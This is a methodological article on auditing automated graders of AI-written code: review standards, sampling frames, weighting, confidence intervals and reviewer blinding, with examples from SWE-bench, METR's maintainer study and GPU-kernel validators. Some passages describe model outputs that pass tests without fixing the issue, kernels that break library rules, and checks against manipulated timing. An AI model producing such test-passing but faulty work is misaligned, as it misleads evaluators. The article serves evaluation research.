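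Clear rules still don't help when the reference itself includes an arbitrary choice. In one SWE-bench task, users of the plotting library matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because its canvas attribute could not be saved. CodeStory's patch saves and reloads the figure without the canvas, while the developers' fix keeps the canvas accessible after reloading. The bug report doesn't specify which behaviour users need, so Wang and colleagues, who judged patches against the report, could not decide whether the patch was correct. A reviewer who required equivalence to the developers' fix would have rejected it.

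The choice has a large effect on their results. Wang and colleagues generated tests on which 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes, so under strict equivalence the precision is at most about 70%. They estimate that only 11.0% of accepted patches are demonstrably wrong, which would make it about 89%. (The second figure treats the many undecidable patches as correct.)

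OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes such mismatches to the long exchanges between people that produce bug reports and code changes in open-source projects. The description, the merged code and the tests don't always match, and the developers may have settled a detail in a discussion that the model never saw. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the same problem in the original SWE-bench, where many task statements allowed several valid readings but the tests covered only one.

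### A checklist drawn from the prompt

A reviewer who judges programs against the prompt doesn't penalise a model for failing to guess the developers' choices. The CONCUR reviewers judged programs partly against the prompt, but they also compared them with a reference solution.

*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a small pilot study, uses a stricter checklist. For each task, the researchers listed the required behaviours and tests in advance. A patch is acceptable only if it satisfies every item and the review finds no blocking defect or risk of breaking existing features. A language model drafts each review and a person corrects it, but neither gives the patch an overall mark for quality. This makes a verdict easy to check, because anyone who disagrees can point to a particular item.

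The main danger is leaving out requirements that are implicit in the prompt. Few bug reports state that the fix must not break anything else. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged incorrect, 11 made the requested change but damaged an unrelated feature. A reviewer using a checklist based only on the text of the report would have passed all 11. Every checklist for changes to existing software therefore needs an item about existing behaviour, whether or not the prompt mentions it.

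### Compliance with a written contract

A contract sets out rules that a prompt often omits, such as which inputs are valid, which libraries the program may use and how to measure its speed. Li, Song and colleagues used contracts with three requirements in their audit of GPU kernels. A program is faulty unless it gives the right outputs on valid inputs, does the core work itself where the task requires that, and reports a running time that covers all of the work.

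They explain the need for such detail with two tasks. One requires a custom addition routine and forbids using a library to do the adding. The other requires a custom matrix multiplication but allows a library's addition routine for a small step at the end. A program for each task could call the same library routine and return the right numbers, but only the matrix multiplication program would comply, and comparing outputs can't reveal that difference.

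Contracts suit contests and specialised benchmarks, where most of the rules are already written down. They are less fair when auditors write them afterwards. Li, Song and colleagues required programs in their two main collections of kernels to do the core work themselves, although the original prompts contained no general ban on using libraries for it. Their own reviewers also allowed some library calls that the strict contract did not. It is reasonable to ask how many accepted kernels are really custom-made, but a low figure doesn't mean that the models ignored their instructions.

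### Willingness to merge

METR tested the most demanding of the four standards in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. Apparently the tests had rejected 31 of these patches, since METR's sample sizes for the accepted ones add up to 265.

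For each patch, the maintainer chose to accept it or request changes. If they requested changes, they gave one main reason: the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. They also estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, and how confident they were. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because it had not prompted the models to write any.

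To compare merge decisions with benchmark scores, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. This is a fairly safe assumption. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix, though METR did not choose those patches at random.

On average, the models' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below their automated score. After METR adjusted for how often maintainers accept human patches, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. METR also found that merge rates had risen more slowly than automated scores, but it considers this weak evidence because the result depends heavily on which models are included.

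The two average gaps imply an automated score of roughly 58% and an unadjusted merge rate of roughly 23%. The precision of the tests by the maintainers' standard was therefore about 40%, or just under 60% after the adjustment. METR says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that the tests accepted, even with the adjustment.

Maintainers refused patches for different reasons depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 produced many more patches that passed the tests and failed only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on that quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models. All five models are now old, so the study is better evidence of maintainers' standard than of what current models can do.

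Some of these refusals would count as false accepts under any of the four standards, because the patch didn't work. Refusals over code quality count only if the standard is whether a project would take the code. Maintainers can also be too generous. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), nine of 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written for performance problems brought no significant speed-up or made things slower. Willingness to merge is therefore not just a stricter version of the other standards, since maintainers may also accept code that doesn't work.

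### Dividing by the human baseline

Reviewers approved 68% of the 47 human patches that had already been merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches reviewers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR left the automated scores unchanged because all the human patches pass the tests.

The division is exactly right if three things are true:

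- All 47 human patches deserve to be merged.
- Maintainers refuse a mergeable patch equally often whether a person or a model wrote it.
- Maintainers never accept a patch that isn't mergeable.

If a share t of the patches is mergeable, maintainers then accept 0.68t, and dividing by 0.68 gives t.

The last condition is doubtful, given what happened with the performance fixes. Suppose that maintainers also accept 10% of the patches they should refuse. Their acceptance rate is then 0.68t + 0.10(1 − t), where t is the share of the models' patches that they should accept. If that rate is 34%, t is about 41%, so dividing 34% by 0.68 to get 50% overstates t.

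The second condition could also fail in the other direction, which would make the adjusted scores too low. Most of the human patches had been reviewed and corrected over several rounds before the projects merged them, whereas the models had one attempt. A mergeable AI patch may therefore be closer to the borderline, and maintainers may reject it more often than a polished human one. They may also have recognised some human patches from their project's history and approved them more readily.

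On the first condition, METR argues that maintainers rejected human patches partly as a matter of taste. They rated these patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so most of the disagreement was probably about final details. But they may also have applied stricter rules than their project had when it merged the patch. In that case, they would make the same decision every time, and the missing 32% wouldn't be noise. Showing each patch to a second maintainer, or to the same one some months later, would help separate the two explanations. METR had only one maintainer for each of two projects, and it divided the scikit-learn patches between the other two maintainers.

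The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 patches. A 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by the baseline is a reasonable way to compare AI patches with the ones that projects have accepted in the past. It is less convincing as a correction for estimating how many patches are "really" mergeable. METR publishes both the raw and the adjusted rate, and the raw rate is the better measure of how often these maintainers would merge a patch as it stands.

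### Writing a review protocol

Whichever standard the researchers choose, reviewers need it as written rules, called a review protocol. The protocol should first list what each reviewer receives. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), each reviewer got the faulty program, the developers' fix, the generated patch, the test files and details of the failing test. That makes sense for judging equivalence, but a reviewer who judges against the prompt should probably write a checklist before seeing the reference solution, because details of that solution may otherwise end up on the checklist.

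The protocol should also state what evidence a verdict requires. To call a program faulty, a reviewer could have to name the requirement it breaks and give an input or a line of code that shows the problem. Some claims need an actual run. The power-system audit in *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* includes a request for a calculation with a simplified "DC" model. The generated program contained this line:

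```python
runpp(net, method='dc')
```

The program looks right, but the library silently ignores the `method` setting and uses the full AC model. The researchers found this by comparing the program's results with those of the proper DC function. They counted the program as faulty even if its answer happened to fall within the permitted tolerance.

Permitted variation is easiest to explain with examples. The same researchers fixed ten borderline cases before any trial reviews, including these:

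| Acceptable | Faulty |
|---|---|
| Different names for the same things | An AC model where the request specifies DC |
| A different but mathematically identical way to combine values | Two errors in units that cancel out |
| A larger analysis that includes the right result | Leaving out a requested change, even if the answer stays the same |

The last faulty case is the most useful because reviewers could easily disagree about it. If the request is to disconnect a power line and report a voltage that the line doesn't affect, a program that skips the disconnection still prints the right number. Under the rule, a program must carry out the requested analysis as well as print the right answer.

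Reviewers should record how serious each fault is, and the protocol should state in advance which faults make a program incorrect. Suppose they read 50 accepted programs and find 5 that give wrong results and 10 that work but have untidy code. The precision is 90% if only behaviour counts and 70% if code quality counts too. If the reviewers recorded only a yes or no for each program, nobody could calculate both figures.

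Reviewers also need a way to say they can't decide. The 2019 study of repair patches offered "I don't know" as an answer. The power-system researchers also separated unresolved cases from defective tasks, where the request allows more than one reasonable answer. This helps because more work may resolve an unclear program but won't fix an ambiguous task. They found that 38 of their 610 programs had defective tasks and left those programs out of the calculation. Researchers should choose a rule for such cases before they know how it will affect the result.

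Finally, the reviewers should try the rules on a few programs outside the main sample, revise them if needed, and then keep them fixed. The power-system team reviewed 20 items in its pilot round and made seven amendments as a result, two of which dealt with ambiguous tasks.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much later changes can matter. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests for a set of short Python tasks but failed a larger set of extra tests. Some programs were wrong, but others failed because an extra test was defective, used an invalid input, expected a different convention or hit a resource limit. In the first trial round, 8 of 24 verdicts turned out to depend on flaws in the tests. In the second, evidence overturned the verdicts on 6 of 20 programs marked as wrong.

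Zhang then audited every program, revising the written rules several times. The share counted as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%, although the programs stayed the same. Zhang argues that each new rule could only excuse programs, so the revisions worked against the paper's claim that the original tests rewarded wrong code. This is a good defence of the claim that a large share was wrong. But the final figure may be too low, because no revision could correct an earlier decision to excuse a program. Zhang published all three figures, so readers can at least see the effect of the rules.

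### Which disputes evidence can settle

Many arguments about standards are about facts that reviewers can check. If two reviewers disagree about whether a program is too slow, they can run it on the largest input the task allows. If they disagree about whether a project would accept a patch, they can ask several of its maintainers. For example, the matplotlib developers could probably say whether a reloaded figure needs its canvas, which would settle whether CodeStory's patch is good enough for the project. But the model could not have learned this from the bug report, so it would be harsh to conclude that it had misread the task.

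Reviewers can also disagree about whether a program is correct when they know exactly what it does. The AlphaCode researchers knew that 21 of their programs were right but slow. Whether to count those as correct depends on whether the researchers want to measure problem-solving or success in contests. Similarly, untidy code may not matter to a company that wants to know if a model can find bugs, but it will matter a lot to a project that has to maintain the code for years. Researchers should choose the standard that matches the claim they want to make, and record each kind of fault separately so that readers with another purpose can recalculate the precision.

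## Which programs to draw, and how many

Even if the auditors judge every program correctly, an audit can give a misleading precision because of which programs were drawn. CONCUR's 92% precision comes from an audit of 115 out of 829 programs. How well it describes the other 714 depends on how Huang and colleagues picked the 115, and on whether 115 is enough.

### The sampling frame

Huang and colleagues drew CONCUR's audit sample only from first attempts, but they also publish pass@3 scores. GPT-4o solves 69 of the 115 problems with one attempt and 95 with three. Across all 23 models, the total rises from 829 to 1,289, so at least 460 of the solutions behind the three-attempt scores could not have been sampled. These solutions may well be faulty more often than the first-attempt ones, since three attempts give faulty programs more chances to pass.

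Precision also depends on the mix of models. The four strongest models wrote 312 of the 829 programs, and the six weakest wrote 31. Precision for the whole frame therefore mostly reflects the stronger models, and adding ten weak models to the ranking could change it even if the oracle stayed the same.

The sampling frame should be a file with one row per accepted program, giving the model, the problem and the attempt. The researchers should save it before drawing the sample. They also have to decide how to handle duplicates. If a model produced the same program five times and the benchmark's score counts it five times, the frame should probably have five rows for it, though a reviewer only needs to read it once.

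### Simple random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, the researchers shuffle the rows and take the first 115. Each program then has a 115/829 chance, or about 14%, of being included, and the share that reviewers confirm is an unbiased estimate of the precision. But chance determines the mix, so the sample may contain too many programs from weak models, or none from a model with only three programs.

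A stratified sample removes some of that luck. The researchers divide the frame into strata, such as one for each model, and draw from each separately. If they take the same fraction of each stratum, they read about 12 of GPT-5's 89 programs and 5 of Gemma 2's 34. The raw share is still right, apart from small rounding effects, and it tends to be slightly more precise if some models' programs are faultier than others'.

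The reviewers could also take five accepted programs from every model to get at least a rough look at each. Three of CONCUR's models have fewer than five, so the reviewers would read all the accepted programs from those models. They would then need to weight the results, because each GPT-5 program in the sample represents about 18 accepted programs, while each one from CodeLlama, which has only seven, represents 1.4.

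### One program per problem

Huang and colleagues write in one place that their sample covers every problem. With 115 programs and 115 problems, that would mean reading exactly one program for each. This design is attractive because it spreads the reviewers' effort over the whole benchmark, but it can badly distort the precision estimate.

Here is a made-up benchmark of about CONCUR's size:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
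|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 60 | 55 | 115 |
| Accepted programs per problem | 12 | 2 | |
| Accepted programs | 720 | 110 | 830 |
| Programs read | 60 | 55 | 115 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/12 | 1/2 | |

The reviewers confirm 106 of the 115 programs, or 92.2%. But hard problems supply almost half of the sample and only 13% of the frame. To correct for this, the researchers count each program as one divided by its inclusion probability. A program for an easy problem counts as 12 and a program for a hard problem counts as 2:

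precision = (sum of 1/π over the confirmed programs) / (sum of 1/π over all programs read)

where π is a program's inclusion probability. Survey statisticians call this kind of weighting Horvitz–Thompson estimation, after the two Americans who published it in 1952.

The answer now depends on where the nine faults are:

- With 1 fault among the easy problems and 8 among the hard ones, the precision is (59 × 12 + 47 × 2) / 830 = 96.6%.
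- With 8 among the easy problems and 1 among the hard ones, it is (52 × 12 + 54 × 2) / 830 = 88.2%.

The raw share is 92.2% in both cases. It estimates the average precision per problem, with every problem counting equally, but most readers will mistake it for the share of accepted programs that are correct.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many programs the oracle accepted for each problem or which problems the nine faults came from, so readers can't do this calculation for CONCUR from the published paper. Faults may be more common on hard problems, in which case the true precision would be above 92%. But a prompt that is easy to satisfy superficially could have many accepted programs and many faults.

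Drawing one program per problem also changes the mix of models in the sample. If only the strongest models solve the hard problems, their programs will be over-represented. The same weights correct for this, as long as each problem's program was drawn at random from its accepted programs.

Some drawing rules, such as requiring the sample to cover every problem and every model, are too complicated for a simple formula to give each program's inclusion probability. The researchers can closely approximate these probabilities by running their sampling script 10,000 times and counting how often it selects each accepted program. Weighting can't correct for programs that had no chance of selection, so the researchers have to remove them from the sampling frame.

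### Samples enriched for errors

Reviewers who read a random sample of the programs a good oracle accepts will spend most of their time on correct programs. To learn how the oracle fails, they can read programs it is likely to have misjudged, such as those on which two oracles disagree.

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, did this with a language model, GPT-4o mini, that served as the last check on database queries. The model read a question, an SQL query and the first ten rows of the query's result, and judged whether the query answered the question faithfully. Analysts at the company had noticed that it often rejected good queries for bad reasons. Two of the authors labelled 234 queries, most of which the model had flagged. They considered 192 faithful, and the model had flagged 148 of those.

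The enriched sample clearly revealed the main cause of the false flags. One database column stores a grade, and its valid values include E for "other" and z for "not provided". When these letters appeared in the results, the judge flagged the query for including invalid grades, although the question did not require excluding them. About two thirds of the false flags were of this kind. When Liu and colleagues stopped showing the judge the result rows, its agreement with the human labels improved a lot.

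However, the enriched sample was a poor guide to how the judge usually performs. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.04 on the enriched sample and 0.42 on 200 other queries, which they describe as a uniform random sample. They note that 0.04 is not typical of the judge in use.

Even the second sample probably wasn't uniform. Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, had labelled 140 of the 200 queries faithful, 20 faithful with a minor issue and 40 unfaithful. In the pool of 1,241 queries that Qwen had judged, the shares were 85.3%, 4.3% and 10.4%, so a uniform draw of 200 should contain about 171, 9 and 21. Such a large difference is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the round numbers suggest that somebody drew a fixed number of queries with each label.

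Liu and colleagues weight each group's results by its share of the pool when they estimate how many queries are faithful. They judged every sampled query in the two groups that Qwen had passed to be faithful, along with 4 of the 40 that Qwen had called unfaithful. The estimate is therefore 85.3% + 4.3% + (10.4% × 0.10), or 90.6%. The unweighted share in the sample, 164 out of 200, is only 82%.

An audit of accepted programs can combine both aims in the same way. For example, an automated check might flag 40 of 829 accepted programs as suspicious. The reviewers read all 40 and a random 75 of the other 789, and they find 20 faulty programs in the suspicious group and 3 in the random sample. Each of those 3 represents about 10.5 programs, so about 52 of the 829 programs are faulty and the estimated precision is 93.8%. The raw share of fault-free programs among the 115 read is 80%. Without the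 random sample, the reviewers could not estimate the precision.

### Confidence intervals

Another random draw of 115 programs would probably have contained a few more or fewer faults. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true precision in about 95% of such draws.

The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval takes the observed share p from n programs and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 106 out of 115, it gives 87.3% to 97.1%. The formula is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1, as it is for a good oracle. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that it can also fail erratically with large samples. If 0.5% of items are faulty, intervals from samples of 591 contain the true rate 94.5% of the time, but with samples of 592 this drops to 79.2%.

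In small evaluations of language models, too, the textbook formula's 95% intervals miss the true value more than 5% of the time. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it only when samples are large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small data sets and found that even with 100 items, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was much worse in Anglin (2026), *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. When the true precision was 95% and the sample had 20 items, only about 66% of the intervals contained it. This is mainly because a sample of 20 has no errors 36% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width at 100%.

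The Wilson interval works much better and needs only a slightly longer formula:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It consists of all the values of the true precision that are reasonably compatible with the observed share. The effect is roughly that of adding four imaginary programs, two correct and two faulty, which pulls the middle of the interval towards 50%. With p = 0.922 and n = 115, the middle is 90.8% and the formula adds and subtracts 5.0 points, so CONCUR's interval is about 86% to 96%. In the AlphaCode audit, 2 of 50 programs gave wrong answers, and the interval for the fault rate is about 1% to 13.5%.

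The Clopper–Pearson interval is also called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit for CONCUR is 85.7%, because an oracle with that precision would produce 106 or more correct programs out of 115 only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is 96.4%, the precision at which the chance of 106 or fewer is 2.5%. With simple random samples from a large population, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. The interval is usually wider than it needs to be.

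| Method | CONCUR: share correct | AlphaCode: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 87.3% to 97.1% | −1.4% to 9.4% |
| Wilson | 85.8% to 95.8% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | 85.6% to 96.0% | 0.4% to 14.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 85.7% to 96.4% | 0.5% to 13.7% |

The Agresti–Coull method adds two correct and two faulty programs to the sample and then applies the textbook formula. Anglin prefers it for its simplicity. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Brown and colleagues recommend the same two for samples of up to 40 and Agresti–Coull for larger ones. For an audit like CONCUR's, the choice between these methods makes a difference of less than one percentage point, so it matters little. The unadjusted textbook formula is the one to avoid, especially for AlphaCode, where it allows a negative fault rate.

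All of these intervals assume a simple random sample, and neither audit quite drew one. The AlphaCode researchers read one solution to each of 50 solved problems, and CONCUR's sample followed an unstated rule about coverage. For the made-up benchmark with easy and hard problems, a rough calculation that treats the draws within each group of problems as random replaces the interval of 86% to 96% with two quite different ones. The interval is 92% to 99% when most of the faults are on the hard problems and 79% to 94% when most are on the easy ones. The second is wider because each fault on an easy problem represents 12 programs.

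### When reviewers find no faults

If every program in the sample is correct, the textbook formula gives a precision of 100% with no margin of error. Bowyer and colleagues show such zero-width intervals for real models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark.

A better bound comes from asking how many faults could have escaped. If a share f of accepted programs is faulty, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives

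f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. If the 100 clean patches in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* were a random sample, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of accepted patches were faulty. To get the limit below 1%, they would have needed 299 patches without an error.

Liu and colleagues handle this well. They confirmed all 140 sampled queries that Qwen had rated faithful, and they report a Wilson interval of 97.3% to 100%. They also confirmed all 20 queries with a minor issue, but the lower limit for that group is 83.9%. The queries rated faithful make up 85.3% of the pool, so if 2.7% of them were unfaithful, the most the interval allows, the 90.6% estimate would fall by 2.3 points.

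### Small frames and related programs

The standard formulas assume that the sample is a tiny part of a very large population. Huang and colleagues read 115 of only 829 programs, so they already knew the verdicts for 14% of the frame. The finite-population correction allows for this by multiplying the standard error by

√( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

where N is the size of the frame. For 115 out of 829 it is 0.93, which narrows the Wilson interval to about 86.3% to 95.6%. If the reviewers had read all 829 programs, the correction would be zero, as it should be, since there would be nothing left to estimate.

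The correction is valid only for a claim about those 829 programs. An estimate of how often Java Pathfinder would be right about next year's models should leave it out, and even then no interval accounts for the difference between this year's programs and next year's.

Programs for the same problem are often related. If a prompt is easy to misread, several models may make the same mistake, and an oracle that misses the fault once will probably miss it every time. Whether this matters depends on how the researchers drew the sample. When Anglin simulated texts from many authors and drew directly from the full collection, the ordinary intervals worked well, even though each author's texts were similar. These intervals become unreliable when researchers pick a few problems and read many programs for each, or when they want their result to hold for problems outside the benchmark.

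The design effect measures how much precision the estimate loses. For groups of equal size it is approximately

1 + ρ(B − 1)

where B is the number of programs per problem and ρ says how similar the verdicts within a problem are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose that reviewers read 10 programs for each of 12 problems and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 120 programs are worth only about 63 independent ones, and the Wilson formula should use 63 instead of 120. (With so few problems, Anglin recommends a further adjustment that makes the interval wider still.)

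Ignoring this grouping can make an interval much less reliable. In one of Anglin's simulations, each author contributed about 30 texts, the true rate was 90% and ρ was about 0.11. The ordinary Agresti–Coull interval, which works well on independent texts, contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common adjustment of the textbook formula for grouped questions also gives bad intervals when the sample is small.

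The remedy at the design stage is to cover more problems and read fewer programs for each. For 400 texts and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin calculates a margin of 4.3 points with 10 texts per author and 9.3 points with 50. There are no standard values of ρ, so auditors have to guess ρ when planning the audit and estimate it from their verdicts afterwards.

Drawing one program per problem is close to ideal for most benchmarks, but 96 of CONCUR's 115 problems belong to families of four similar problems. If ρ within a family were 0.1, the design effect for those problems would be 1.3, and an interval meant to cover new problems would be about 14% wider.

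### How many programs to read

To choose a sample size, the researchers first decide how large a margin of error, d, they can tolerate. They also need a guess at the precision, p, perhaps from a small pilot. For a simple random sample,

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

An expected precision of 92% and a margin of 5 points require a sample of 113 programs, almost exactly the number Huang and colleagues read. A margin of 3 points requires 314. If the frame is small, an auditor can divide the sample size n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is the number of programs in the frame. With the 3-point margin, a claim about only the 829 accepted CONCUR programs would therefore need 228, about twice as many as the reviewers read.

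Anglin gives slightly larger numbers, because they are for Agresti–Coull intervals:

| Expected precision | ±10 points | ±7.5 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 108 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 69 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 48 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many programs. A mediocre oracle also takes more programs to audit than a good one, so a team unsure of its oracle's precision should plan for the lower value. Only accepted programs count towards these numbers. If the oracle accepts a third of what the models write, reading 145 accepted programs means generating at least 435.

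Estimating precision separately for each model requires reading many more programs. At 145 programs per model, CONCUR's 23 models would require 3,335, four times as many as the oracle accepted. For most of the models, the reviewers could read every accepted program and still know little about the oracle's precision on that model's future programs. A more realistic plan is to group the models into two or three strata, such as strong and weak, and read enough programs from each to see whether the precision differs.

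Comparing two oracles also takes more reading than people expect. Suppose two audits of 115 programs each give precisions of 92% and 87%. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the oracles could easily be equally precise. If both oracles have judged the same programs, it's more efficient to review one sample and use the verdicts for both.

Researchers should decide how many programs to review before the reviews begin. If they keep reviewing until the precision looks respectable, their estimate will be too high.

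### KernelAudit: one sample for six oracles

The November 2026 study of GPU kernels by Li, Song and colleagues uses most of these methods in a single audit. It covers six oracles, which they call validators: CUDA-Agent, KernelBench, KernelGYM, robust-kbench, DeepReinforce and MusaCoder. All six run a kernel on a few inputs and compare its output with a reference, with different tolerances. CUDA-Agent and MusaCoder also look for forbidden library calls, and DeepReinforce has checks against manipulated timing. (The researchers rebuilt DeepReinforce and MusaCoder from published descriptions, so those two may differ from the originals.)

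The frame has 716 records from seven collections, including 60 kernels that the researchers built to call a library. They ran their own audit tool on all of them. For example, the tool tests whether a kernel relies on a library routine by replacing the routine's output with random noise and checking whether the kernel's final answer changes. The tool passed 172 records, failed 397 and was inconclusive on 147.

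Human reviewers then checked a sample of 120. Li, Song and colleagues sorted the frame by collection and by the tool's verdict, which gave 18 strata, and drew 45 records that the tool had passed, 45 that it had failed and 30 undecided ones. The inclusion probabilities were very uneven:

| Collection and tool's verdict | In frame | Drawn | Inclusion probability | Each record represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
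| AI-CUDA-Engineer, passed | 91 | 26 | 0.286 | 3.5 |
| AI-CUDA-Engineer, failed | 107 | 14 | 0.131 | 7.6 |
| CUDA-L1, undecided | 162 | 19 | 0.117 | 8.5 |

The tool's verdicts on some records changed after the draw as better evidence came in. Of the 120 records, 47 now count as passed, 54 as failed and 19 as undecided. Li, Song and colleagues rightly kept the original inclusion probabilities, because a record's chance of selection depends on its stratum at the time of the draw.

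Two reviewers inspected each kernel and the results of rerunning it, without seeing the tool's or the validators' verdicts. A third person decided the 29 records they disagreed on. Of the 120 kernels, 51 were faulty, 65 were clean and 4 remained unknown. The raw faulty share is 42.5%. Weighting the published counts for each stratum raises it to about 52% of the whole frame, mostly because the sample over-represents kernels that the tool had passed, and nearly all of those were clean.

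For each validator, the researchers then took the sampled kernels that it had accepted and calculated the weighted share that the reviewers called faulty. Their main results are for the two largest collections, CUDA-L1 and AI-CUDA-Engineer, and leave out kernels that the tool could not decide:

| Validator | Accepted and decided | Faulty according to the tool | Faulty according to reviewers | 95% interval |
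|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 214 | 56.1% | 44.2% | 29.9% to 50.0% |
| KernelBench | 291 | 69.8% | 49.7% | 33.3% to 53.3% |
| KernelGYM | 329 | 70.8% | 51.6% | 37.4% to 56.8% |
| robust-kbench | 277 | 69.7% | 46.1% | 28.5% to 50.5% |
| DeepReinforce | 267 | 64.8% | 50.6% | 36.7% to 57.3% |
| MusaCoder | 231 | 59.3% | 50.6% | 35.5% to 55.4% |

About half of the accepted kernels were faulty by human judgement. The tool's figures are higher, at least partly because it applied a stricter rule about library calls than the reviewers did. Leaving out the undecided kernels made little difference, since the human estimates for all accepted kernels are between 43.7% and 52.1%.

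The intervals are wide because only 73 of the 120 sampled records come from these two collections, and no validator accepted all 73. The intervals overlap too much to tell from the human verdicts which validator is best.

Li, Song and colleagues calculated the intervals by simulation. For each stratum, they drew plausible shares of faulty, clean and unknown kernels, based on the sampled labels plus half an imaginary kernel of each kind. They used these shares to fill in labels for the unreviewed kernels and calculated the validator's fault rate. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method accounts for the small size of the frame, and it doesn't treat a stratum as perfect just because a few sampled kernels were clean.

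The imaginary kernels probably also explain why the estimates are so close to the top of their intervals. If a stratum has two sampled kernels and both are faulty, the average faulty share in the simulation is 71%, while the weighted estimate uses 100%. These differences add up across many small strata. The intervals therefore depend noticeably on the half-kernel assumption, and would have depended on it less with a larger sample.

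The same paper shows how much the frame matters. A separate experiment used the same validators on different kernels, drawn from a pool of 232 tasks with five kernels each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 696 of the kernels in the pool. For each task, a validator's choice was the first kernel it accepted in a fixed order. Reviewers labelled every choice, so these results have no sampling error. Of CUDA-Agent's choices, 15.1% were faulty, compared with 44.2% in the main collections. For robust-kbench, the figures were 40.5% and 46.1%.

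Li, Song and colleagues report that reviewers found a defect in 76.3% of the kernels that their own tool had failed, after weighting. They call this figure the tool's positive predictive value (PPV), counting a defect as a "positive". It is easy to misread because PPV is often another name for precision. The closest thing to the tool's precision as an oracle is its negative predictive value, the share of passed kernels that were clean, which is 93.4%. The precision of the six validators on the main collections is 100% minus the reviewers' fault rates, or about 48% to 56%.

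## Who reviews, and what they are allowed to know

The CONCUR reviewers were authors of the benchmark and apparently worked without blinding. Their verdicts may still be correct, but some of the programs must have been borderline, and the reviewers could have favored the grader in those cases because a high precision would have helped their paper. Researchers can guard against this bias by bringing in outside reviewers, hiding information from the reviewers, or both.

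### Four things to hide

Medical researchers have thought about this for much longer. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, distinguishes five groups of people whose knowledge of the treatments could bias a trial, including patients, healthcare providers and the assessors who judge how patients are doing. A code reviewer's job is closest to the assessor's, and "blind review" of code can mean hiding any of four things:

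| Hidden from the reviewer | Bias it guards against |
|---|---|
| The oracle's verdict | Deferring to the oracle |
| The model that wrote the program | Trusting a strong model's code and doubting a weak one's |
| The other reviewer's judgement | Copying it, or giving way to a more confident colleague |
| The result the authors hope for | Settling doubtful cases in favour of that result |

The other reviewer's judgement is the easiest thing to hide, since the reviewers only have to submit their verdicts separately. Hiding it also makes their rate of agreement informative.

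Reviewers may recognise a model by its style even after its name is removed. Some models write long comments or often use particular variable names. The researchers can ask reviewers at the end to guess which model wrote each program. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

The hoped-for result is the hardest thing to hide from reviewers, because authors who review already know it and outside reviewers may guess it. The direction of the bias depends on the paper. People presenting a new benchmark want its oracle to look accurate, while people presenting a tool that detects faulty programs want to find many of them.

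### When every program was accepted

In an audit of precision, reviewers who know that the sample contains only accepted programs also know the oracle's verdict on every one. A reviewer who has just confirmed thirty programs in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

The remedy is to mix in programs that the grader rejected, so that reviewers can't be sure of its verdict on any program. The rejected programs have to look plausible, because one that doesn't compile is obviously a reject. Reviewers should judge all the programs by the same standard, since the grader may have rejected some wrongly. The precision calculation excludes the rejected programs.

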